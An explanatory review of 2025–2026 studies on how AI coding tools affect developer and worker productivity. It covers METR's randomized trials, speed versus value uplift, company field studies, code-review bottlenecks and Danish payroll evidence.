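The trial had only sixteen developers. This matters less than it may seem for the estimate itself, because the researchers randomized each of the 246 tasks separately and every developer worked under both conditions, so a very able programmer contributed to both sides of the comparison. The small sample matters more for whether the result applies to other developers. Participants came from the researchers' own professional networks and from messages to active contributors, so the sixteen aren't a random sample even of experienced open-source developers. The researchers estimated that AI slowed three quarters of the sixteen and sped up the rest, but these individual estimates are rough because each developer did only about 15 tasks.

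Critics have focused more on the participants' lack of practice with the tools. In a blog post also titled *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Willison suggests that AI-assisted programming has a steep learning curve and that the developers in the trial were still learning. Nearly all the participants had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor.

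Becker and colleagues found little sign that developers got better at using AI with practice. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as newcomers. Excluding each person's first eight tasks with AI barely changed the result, and the slowdown showed no clear trend over the first 50 hours of use. Only one developer in the original analysis had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and AI sped that person up by roughly 25%. After publication, a second participant told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks in the experienced group reduces its gain to about zero.

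This is decent evidence against a quick learning effect, but it is almost no evidence about developers who have used such tools every working day for a year, since two people are too few to settle that question. The researchers had told the expert forecasters that only a quarter of the participants had used Cursor, a preliminary figure that was too low, and the experts still predicted large time savings. Lack of practice may explain part of the slowdown, but few people expected it to be decisive.

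The tasks were also shorter than usual. One participant said that they came from the "small end" of his normal work, and the trial left out activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. Small, well-defined tasks should suit AI, which would make the slowdown more surprising. But experts can also finish such tasks quickly without help, so writing a prompt and reading the answer takes up a larger share of the total time. Becker and colleagues can't tell which effect was larger.

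Participants chose which tasks to list, so they could have left out the ones they would hate to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so omitting them would make it look worse than it is. The developers, however, described their tasks as "completely standard" and as work they would have done anyway. Heavy users of AI may also have avoided the trial. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he would be unlikely to join a similar study because he didn't want to give up AI on half of his work. In METR's later repeat of the trial, many participants admitted to holding tasks back. How common this was in early 2025 is unknown, so the true effect of AI on all of the developers' work may have been somewhat better than the estimate.

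### What the researchers say the result does not show

Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI fails to speed up most software developers, because their participants and projects aren't typical of the profession. Their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects, or for people working in unfamiliar code. They studied only programming, so the trial is no evidence about other kinds of work. They also don't claim that AI was useless to their participants, since it seems to have helped some of them.

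The researchers also warn that people might have got more out of the same models with better instructions, more computing power per request, or training on the project's own code. Developers with much more practice with the tools might have gained too. The researchers explicitly leave open the possibility that later AI systems could speed up the same developers on the same projects.

That last warning limits the trial's value as evidence about timelines. Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus. According to Newman, none of them had yet adopted Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, agents to which a developer can hand over a whole task. Becker and colleagues regard the slowdown as some evidence that AI was less capable in practice than its benchmark scores suggested. But they describe the progress of AI agents over the previous one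 to two years as immense, and they thought that if it continued, developers in the same setting might soon see a significant speedup.

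## The attempt to repeat that trial, and what replaced it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. In February 2026 it announced that the data were too unreliable to measure AI's current effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR has since turned to other methods, including an analysis of its own staff's sessions with AI, a survey of technical workers, and a pilot that compares two AI models on the same task.

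### What the repeat trial found

The repeat was larger and more varied than the original. It collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories from 57 developers, ten of them from the original sixteen. The median participant had ten years of experience. The 47 newcomers worked on a wider range of projects, some of them small or recent. METR kept the basic procedure but paid $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate. The tools had also changed, as more and more open-source developers took up agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025.

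| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither group provides firm evidence that AI saved time. There is better evidence of a change since early 2025. The returning developers' interval overlaps with the original one only between 2% and 9% more time, so AI had probably become more useful to them, though with only ten developers the size of the gain is very uncertain.

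The newcomers' estimated gain was smaller, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance. They might have been expected to gain more, since participants in the original trial said that AI did worse in large, complex code bases. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the public data for all participants together and found a speedup of 6%.

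Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented the new results as an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from the ten returning developers alone, and METR doesn't trust it. METR's own summaries vary in confidence. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", while the full post calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The post bases its view that developers had probably become faster on conversations with participants, but such impressions were misleading in the original trial.

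### How the design broke

Developers who join the trial agree to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. In early 2025 this was a minor nuisance, but by the end of the year many found it unacceptable. One of the original participants, asked to return, wanted to help, "but also I really like using AI!" Another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The people who refuse are those who expect the most from AI, and they are probably among those who gain the most, so their absence makes the measured gain too small.

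The lower pay probably made refusals more common. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the pay and the tools changed at the same time, so the trial can't separate their effects.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI, and wrote, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

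An example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight ordinary tasks take 5 hours each without AI and 4.8 hours with it. The other two, like those in the quotation, take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it.

- All ten tasks take 80 hours without AI and 42.4 hours with it, a reduction of 47%.
- The eight ordinary tasks take 40 hours without AI and 38.4 hours with it, a reduction of 4%.

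If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial's result is 4%, the same as the estimate for the new developers. METR's statistical method averages proportional changes, so it would have given 39% rather than 47% on all ten tasks, but the gap would still be large. Random assignment doesn't prevent this bias, because it ensures a fair comparison only among the tasks that developers submit, and the bias arises earlier, when they choose those tasks.

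Some developers also didn't finish tasks they had submitted when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI. One developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. If people mostly give up on the long and tedious ones, the no-AI tasks that get finished are quicker than the full set would have been, and AI looks less helpful than it is.

Agents also made it harder to record time, because an agent may work on its own for half an hour while the developer does something unrelated. Reporting the whole half hour makes AI look slower than it was, while reporting only the few minutes spent on instructions and checking leaves out the time lost switching back and forth and makes AI look a little faster. Timing one task at a time also misses a possible benefit, because a person who runs several agents at once may finish more in a day even if no single task gets quicker.

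METR considered two other problems less severe. Developers said they chose different kinds of work when they had agents, and the quality of their code sometimes differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. The direction of these biases is unclear. Measured time savings would overstate the productivity gain if developers wrote fewer tests with AI, and understate it if they wrote more.

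Overall, METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's effect on these developers, but it is hard to say how much larger the true effect is. METR notes that refusals and withheld tasks seem to involve a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. TFD tried a rough correction using the public data, where the speedup was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, 5% on the rest, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favorable cases in the data. These assumptions, which were chosen to lean high, gave a speedup of about 20%.

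This correction is limited to gains that appear in the data. If the withheld tasks include some that AI shortens from 20 hours to two, nothing in the data resembles them. However, the 20-hour figure is one developer's guess about work that nobody did by hand, and guesses of this kind misled people in the original trial.

This bias grows as AI becomes more useful, since fewer people are then willing to work without it, and the trial misses more of the gain. METR expects the problem to get worse as models improve. A result of 4% from late 2025 is therefore poor support for the claim that AI's gains are small, though it doesn't show that they are large either.

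METR listed several ways around the problem, most of which have drawbacks. Shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay might persuade people to follow the rules. Researchers could randomize by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would remove much of the incentive to withhold tasks, but it would increase refusals and require more participants for the same precision. They could also go back to giving everyone the same fixed task, as in the early GitHub Copilot experiments, but that would be less realistic than letting developers work on their own projects.

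### Speed uplift and value uplift

In the example with ten tasks, AI saves 36 hours on the two large ones only if the developer would otherwise have spent 40 hours doing them by hand. If the developer would have skipped both, AI saved no time on them. It let the developer get two extra results in four hours, neither of which had seemed worth 20 hours of work.

**Speed uplift** is how much faster a person completes a given set of tasks with AI, and **value uplift** is how much more valuable the person's total work is with AI. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) points out that speed uplift depends on which tasks one counts. "Old tasks" are those a person would do in a typical day without AI, and "new tasks" are those the same person chooses once AI is available. The two speed measures are

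uplift on old tasks = (time the old tasks take without AI) / (time the old tasks take with AI)

uplift on new tasks = (time the new tasks take without AI) / (time the new tasks take with AI).

METR gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. She still spends four hours on each activity, so she produces four documents and eight pull requests.

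With AI, her old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, an uplift of 50%. The value of her work rises by an amount between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises 41%, from 4 to about 5.7.

The old tasks give the lower figure because she could do the same work as before and use the time saved to do more of it, and she will change her mix of tasks only if that is better still. The new tasks give the higher figure because she chose them partly for how quickly she could do them with AI. Without AI she wouldn't have written eight pull requests, and she could have produced equally valuable work in less than twelve hours by choosing a different mix.

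The gap widens as AI speeds up some tasks more than others. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and a document takes an hour either way, the uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. The same person using the same tool could therefore report a gain of 67% or 200%, depending on which tasks they counted.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that value uplift lies between the two speed measures if people divide their time optimally and doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value. METR acknowledges that this ordering can fail when people misjudge where AI helps. That limitation matters because the developers in the original trial kept using AI on tasks that it made slower.

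METR researchers call a task that people do only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began building apps for himself with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Something that would have taken him months now took minutes, which felt like a huge increase in productivity. But he had built almost no such apps before, and the two economists take this as evidence that the apps were worth little to him compared with the effort they used to take. They suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while growth in output and total factor productivity remains modest.

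This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that tasks people take on only because AI makes them faster are always worth little. If nobody did a task that took 200 hours, it was probably worth less than 200 hours of work, but it could still have been worth 150, and doing it in one hour would then be a large gain. How to read the studies that follow depends heavily on whether most new AI-assisted work is closer to that case or to a personal app, which is an empirical question.

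### What seven people's transcripts showed

Coding agents keep a record of each session. These records already exist, so researchers can study them without asking anyone to give up AI. In an exploratory study from February 2026, a METR researcher analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had generated in January. For each person and day, the study calculated

time savings factor = (estimated time without AI) / (time spent with AI).

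The researcher estimated the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if the person was running several sessions. To estimate the time without AI, one OpenAI model condensed the transcripts and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output. GPT-5 was instructed to ignore failed or abandoned work and the effort of setting up agents. A person who was active in twelve windows, or two hours, and whose work GPT-5 estimated at eight hours would have a factor of 4.

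The seven factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at the same time, while the others averaged 1.05 to 1.5. Running more agents may produce the higher savings, but a sample of seven people is too small to establish that, and the extra work that parallel agents do may be less valuable.

The researcher regards these figures as a soft upper bound on how much AI raised each person's productivity, because the estimates of time without AI are probably too long. GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates by staff members, but most were longer. When several of the staff estimated their own speedup on a few days, every answer was lower than the factor calculated from the transcripts. The model compared them with a generic experienced engineer, but people are usually faster than that at work they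 specialize in.

Cadillac tasks, which people wouldn't have done without AI, also raise the factor. One staff member judged that about three and a half of eight pull requests were Cadillac tasks. These made up about 47% of the time the eight would have taken by hand.

The transcripts also leave out everything people did without Claude Code. Suppose someone spends four hours a day coding four times as fast with Claude Code and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's output would have taken 20 hours, so the overall speedup is 2.5. That figure applies to the mix of tasks the person does now that they have AI. If they had also spent half of each day coding before AI, the old day's work would now take five hours instead of eight, a speedup of only 1.6. The speedup measured from transcripts is only a soft upper bound on the overall speedup, because a person might gain even more from AI outside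 Claude Code, although the researcher thinks this unlikely for these seven.

So the study is decent evidence that these people worked considerably faster on the tasks they gave to Claude Code, but little evidence about how much more valuable their work became. They also work at an organization that studies AI agents, so they probably use agents better than most people do.

### What 349 technical workers reported

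Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 people who ran teams or companies. The survey asked separately about speed and value. For speed, respondents estimated how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times as long.

Respondents answered three questions about value. They estimated how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, the team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

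The gap between speed and value is in the direction METR expected, but smaller than expected. For example, its researchers had imagined an academic who spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The academic's speed uplift for the week would be about 3.9 (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), although the website might hardly matter to the research.

Asked about value over time, the median respondent reported 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 figure is a reason for caution because, in the trial METR ran around that month, AI slowed developers down while they believed it was speeding them up by about as much as the survey respondents remember. The two groups differ, so this doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but it shows that a figure of this size can come from a mistaken impression.

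METR has other reasons to think the answers may be too high. Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that they were more realistic because they knew about the earlier misjudgment. They may instead have corrected for it too much, or they may do work that AI helps less.

The researchers looked closely at seven people who answered 10 times or more to at least two of the value questions. They could see public results for two of the seven and are confident that both overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that didn't match what METR knew of current agents. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The researchers had too little information to judge the remaining two.

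The sample is another problem. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR recruited many others through its staff's professional contacts. People who answer a long survey about AI probably have stronger opinions about it than those who don't. People who used AI more also reported larger gains, so having too many enthusiasts in the sample would raise the median.

Respondents were reasonably consistent, and METR removed only 10 of 359 for implausible answers. But consistency shows only that people hold a stable belief about their productivity. METR also asked what respondents would give up to keep AI tools, and the median answer was 29% of a month's salary. METR considers this weak evidence because it had to estimate salaries with an AI model, the answers varied widely, and much of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer.

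METR still thinks the average value gain could be as high as the survey found. It recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge an employee's output more soberly than the employee does.

### Comparing one model with another

If people won't work without AI, researchers can let everyone use it and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which is a program that further trains an existing AI model. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

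Everyone did the same task, so nobody could withhold the most suitable tasks or raise the figure by doing extra work of little value. But the pilot measures only the difference between two models, not how much either one helps compared with no AI. It also covers a single task with a clear measure of success, the kind on which models have been improving fastest. Still, a 1.8-fold gain from switching models suggests that productivity estimates can go out of date quickly.

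METR has also started to study whole companies. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's AI research, although the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed.

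## A software company that set out to double its output with AI

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers through 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests are a weak measure of output, as the early GitHub Copilot trials showed, but the gain is among the largest that any field study has found. The study used existing records, so nobody had to give up AI to produce the data.

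The unnamed company sells a customer support platform to businesses. Its engineers had no spending limit on commercial AI tools. They started with Cursor in early 2025, and most took up Claude Code after the mandate. By April 2026, about 90% of new pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label.

Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. Hiring doesn't explain the rise, because the 246 developers who were there throughout increased their output by even more. Claude Code cost $42 per developer in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026, so its cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

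### Separating AI from everything else that changed

The doubling alone isn't enough to tell how much AI contributed, because the whole company was under pressure to raise this one number and early AI users were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues. The researchers therefore used staggered difference-in-differences, a version of the method for rollouts where people start at different times.

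Suppose Ana and Ben each open 20 pull requests a month. Ana starts using AI in September and Ben doesn't. By December she opens 33 a month and he opens 22. Ben's 10% rise represents the effect of anything that raised everyone's output, such as the mandate, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.65 / 1.10 = 1.5, or a gain of 50%.

Ben starts in January, and by March he also opens 33, a rise of 50%. Ana keeps improving over the same months, from 33 to 40, or 21%. If nothing else changed at the company, AI raised Ben's output by 50%. But using Ana as the comparison for Ben gives 1.50 / 1.21 = 1.24, a gain of only 24%, because it counts her continuing improvement as a general trend. The simplest form of the method includes some comparisons like this. Researchers can avoid them by comparing each new user only with people who haven't started yet, though that group shrinks as the rollout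 goes on.

Every version assumes that, without AI, Ana's output would have risen in the same proportion as Ben's. Developers' output at the company was flat in the months before they took up AI, which supports the assumption. But this doesn't rule out that some people changed other habits, such as working longer, in the same month they started using AI.

### A gain that grew over months

The mandate itself seems to have done little. In the simplest model, output rose by about 10% after the announcement for reasons other than a developer's own use of AI, but this increase disappears in a fuller model. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with their accumulated use, measured by the number of AI-written lines they had produced up to the previous month.

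Their estimates of the total gain depend heavily on what they compare with what.

| Comparison | Output with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Raw rise per active developer, early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09 times |
| Same developer at April 2026 levels of use, allowing for the mandate | 1.72 times |
| The same, allowing for everything that affected the whole company in each month | 1.46 times |
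| Average over all months of use, allowing for the mandate | 1.42 times |
| The same, allowing for everything that affected the whole company in each month | 1.22 times |
| Average gain compared only with developers who hadn't started yet (two methods) | 1.14 and 1.18 times |

The researchers take 1.46 as their main estimate. They also estimated the gain by time since a developer's first use and found factors of 1.51 after three months, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine. These later estimates adjust only for the mandate, so they probably include some of the general rise in early 2026.

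Neither of the two lowest estimates is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they count the steep company-wide rise in output in early 2026 as a change that would have happened without AI. Some developers in the comparison group had also used AI. Of the 113 whom the usage logs classed as never having used it, 36 had opened at least one pull request with the AI label. But if something other than AI was raising everyone's output in those months, the low estimates are closer to the truth. The evidence that AI raised output is good, but any single estimate of the gain warrants caution.

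It is also unclear how much of the growth came from practice and how much from better models. Anthropic released three stronger models during the study, and developers who used AI heavily would have gained most from each. The researchers tried to separate the two causes by estimating a jump at each release. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and the estimated effect was as large as for the real ones, so their method was evidently picking up general trends. Whichever cause mattered more, a trial lasting a few weeks would have captured little beyond the first 12%.

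He and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The company was keen on AI, paid for as much of it as people wanted, had many new repositories and had set a public target. Few employers combine all four. However, the bound applies only to ordinary companies with the same tools and does not limit what models released after April 2026 can do.

### Whether the extra pull requests were real work

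The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, so developers don't seem to have raised their output by splitting work into smaller pieces, as a target like this encourages. At April 2026 levels of AI use, they opened 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many overall, so the increase wasn't mostly routine work. The breakdown by type is rough because a third of pull requests had titles too vague to classify, and AI tends to write clearer titles than people do.

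Longer hours explain some of the gain. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month in April 2026, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

These checks make it unlikely that people simply gamed the number. They don't show how much the extra code was worth, and longer pull requests may partly reflect AI's wordier style. METR found the same gap between speed and value in its survey of technical workers.

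### Who gained

In the early trials, novices usually gained most, but here the gains were similar across the engineering grades. Starting to use AI was associated with a rise of 27% for the most junior grade, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for staff engineers, the next grade up, and these differences could be due to chance. Managers gained 86%, probably because many had been writing little code and AI let them contribute again.

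The gains varied more with the age of the code than with the rank of the developer. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones. The 12% rise isn't statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups is. The company's oldest code dates from 2012, and the result fits well with METR's 2025 trial, where AI slowed experienced developers working on projects that were about ten years old on average. But the newer repositories also use more modern languages, so age may not be the reason for the difference.

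### Larger studies at Microsoft, and a small one in Norway

One company's results could be a fluke, but Microsoft has published two studies of its own engineers that cover far more people. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) followed 16,223 engineers for 43 weeks of 2025 and compared each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in weeks of heavy Copilot use than in weeks without it, at similar amounts of time spent in code editors and web browsers. They completed 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 21% more in weeks of light use.

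Engineers may use Copilot most in weeks when their work happens to suit it, which could account for the gain. Heilman and colleagues tested several versions of this explanation. An engineer's Copilot use barely predicted how many pull requests teammates completed, so a deadline shared by the whole team doesn't explain the gain. Using AI in Word or Outlook didn't predict extra pull requests either. The gain was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files, which is evidence against engineers splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The researchers acknowledge that their tests couldn't rule out the possibility that weeks of heavy Copilot use contained easier tasks.

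The 40% is also a comparison between the extremes of Copilot use. Engineers didn't use it in about a third of the weeks, and the rest were split almost equally between light, moderate and heavy use. If the whole association were causal, the average gain over all weeks would be roughly 23%.

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. They used the output of engineers who adopted neither tool to predict how much early adopters would have merged without the tools. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. Microsoft's engineers already had an older version of Copilot in their editors, so this gain probably comes on top of whatever that version provided.

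An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found a gain that vanished within three months. At Microsoft the gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the uncertainty intervals overlap too much to establish a decline. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the tools have improved and because the Cursor study averaged over whole projects, where less enthusiastic users join over time and lower the average. In weeks with at least five days of use, engineers merged 50% more than in their own weeks without the tools, though heavy weeks may contain easier work.

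The researchers in both studies work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and Murphy-Hill worked on both. It is somewhat reassuring that their results are close to the 26% Cui and colleagues found in randomized experiments.

He and colleagues cite *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) as finding no significant change in the public sector. The study covers the technology division of NAV, a large Norwegian public agency, from September 2022 to September 2024, with a year on each side of Copilot's introduction. The 25 developers who took up Copilot did not commit significantly more often afterwards. They had already been committing more than twice as often as the 14 who didn't, so a comparison made only after the rollout would have wrongly attributed that gap to Copilot.

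None of the 25 said that their productivity had fallen, even though many made fewer commits than before. But 39 people are too few to detect a gain of 10% or 20%, and the data end before coding agents came into general use. The study is a good warning about selection effects and provides little evidence about AI in 2026.

### Code review, where the cost fell

At the company with the mandate, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI as well. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Among pull requests of the same size by the same author, those with the AI label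 took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision.

The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) stayed about flat, falling slightly, although less careful review might be expected to let more faults through. In the week after merging AI-written code, developers were more likely to open a bug fix, but they were also more likely to open a new feature by nearly the same margin, so they seem to have been doing more work overall rather than mostly repairing faults. These measures are coarse, and reverts miss faults that nobody notices quickly. Michels and colleagues also point out that organizations' software delivery was already becoming less stable by the time of the 2024 DORA report, a survey of tens of thousands of developers. The company's data are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't settle whether the code is becoming harder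 to maintain.

Reviewers elsewhere describe the same strain. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. They also reported, by 49% to 26%, that they met authors who couldn't explain their own changes more often than before. One interviewee complained that "leaders just assume that AI can do something in 40 minutes" and don't allow time for the review.

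Most respondents thought AI had made their own reviewing faster and better, but those who used it for review found it no easier to keep up, and if anything slightly harder. Newman and colleagues suspect that overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI. That is plausible, but it also means that AI review hadn't yet removed the overload.

This bottleneck is one reason twice as many pull requests needn't mean twice as much software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with Microsoft's data on AI use. Developers who had adopted successive tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the versions that go out to users.

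Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two inputs can't replace each other at all. If both inputs count equally, that figure implies

output = (½ × *code*⁻³ + ½ × *human effort*⁻³)^(−1/3),

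with both inputs starting at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays fixed raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustration, but the ceiling follows from the low elasticity, and it lifts only when AI also takes over the later stages or people put more effort into them.

The last stage is getting people to use the software. Across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall since mid-2025 but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data are not enough to tell which.

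## Danish payroll records after two years of chatbots

Nobody counts what teachers or accountants produce the way software companies can count what each developer submits. To study a wider range of jobs, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, matched Danish surveys about chatbots with monthly records of pay and hours. Chatbot users said they saved about 3% of their working hours, but neither their pay nor their hours changed compared with non-users. The revision published ten months later, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), keeps this result but interprets it quite differently.

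### Linking a survey to the payroll

The national statistics office can send invitations to every Dane's digital mailbox. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, the researchers invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful: accountants, customer support staff, financial advisors, HR professionals, IT support staff, journalists, legal professionals, marketers, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They picked workplaces at random and invited the relevant staff at each, so they could compare workplaces as well as individuals.

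The 2024 round collected about 25,000 complete responses from 7,000 workplaces. Only 22% of those invited completed it, so the researchers checked whether the people who answered were unusual. They had randomly varied the size of the prizes they offered, and the additional people drawn in by larger prizes used chatbots about as much as the rest.

The researchers sent invitations to people already in the national registers and could therefore link nearly all the responses to monthly earnings, hours and occupations. These records come from the tax authorities and don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion of AI.

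Chatbot users earned about 7% more than comparable non-users, but payroll records show that this gap existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A survey alone would have missed this, and the gap could have looked like a reward for using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare how pay changed after ChatGPT's release, and found that users' pay had risen no faster than other people's. They point to a similar dispute over computers. In 1993 Alan Krueger reported that people who used computers at work earned more, and John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke responded with a paper whose title asked whether pencils had changed the wage structure too.

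Workers choose whether to use chatbots, so something else could have held back users' pay while AI was raising it. The study therefore also compared workers by their employer's chatbot policy. For a typical worker, employer encouragement raised the likelihood of having used chatbots at work from 47% to 83%, but encouraged workers' pay didn't rise relative to other workers' pay either.

A comparison of users with non-users still misses effects that both groups share. If chatbots had cut every accountant's pay by 5%, the comparison would show no effect. The revision offers some evidence against such shared effects. The 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots hadn't affected their pay.

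### Time saved and pay in the 2025 version

Users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours. Average savings ranged from 0.6% for teachers whose schools didn't encourage chatbots to 6.8% for marketers whose employers did. Trials in some of the same occupations had found gains above 15%, but they tested jobs in which the tool is useful almost continuously. The typical Danish user used a chatbot only every third or fourth day.

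The estimate of time saved is rough because respondents chose from broad bands. The revision reports an average of 3.0% and counts "15 to 60 minutes" as 37.5 minutes per day of use. Saving that much once a week amounts to 1.6% of a 40-hour week.

The payroll records, which ran to June 2024, showed no effect of chatbots on earnings, hours or hourly wages. The confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 1%, but for single occupations they generally excluded only effects above 6%.

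In the survey, 97% of workers said chatbots had not affected their earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard compared each person's reported time savings with the reported effect on pay and estimated that 3% to 7% of the gain reached workers' earnings. At that rate, a worker who earns 40,000 kroner a month and saves 2.8% of their hours would get an extra 34 to 78 kroner a month. The time savings and pay effects are both workers' own estimates, and the researchers urge some caution because the payroll data are too noisy to confirm the rate.

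### Why saved hours need not change pay or recorded hours

A worker who saves 2.8% of a 40-hour week gains 67 minutes. The payroll still shows 40 hours, because it records the hours an employer pays for. Recorded hours fall only if the employer shortens the contract or the employee asks to work less.

Some of the 67 minutes may turn into slack. Fewer than 10% of users who saved time said they took more breaks or leisure, though people may be reluctant to admit this in an official survey. Small savings scattered over the week are also hard to use for anything substantial.

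Most users (80% in the 2025 version) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks exist only because of AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. In the revision, 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of chatbots, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use. This work may be necessary, but it doesn't mean the school teaches more.

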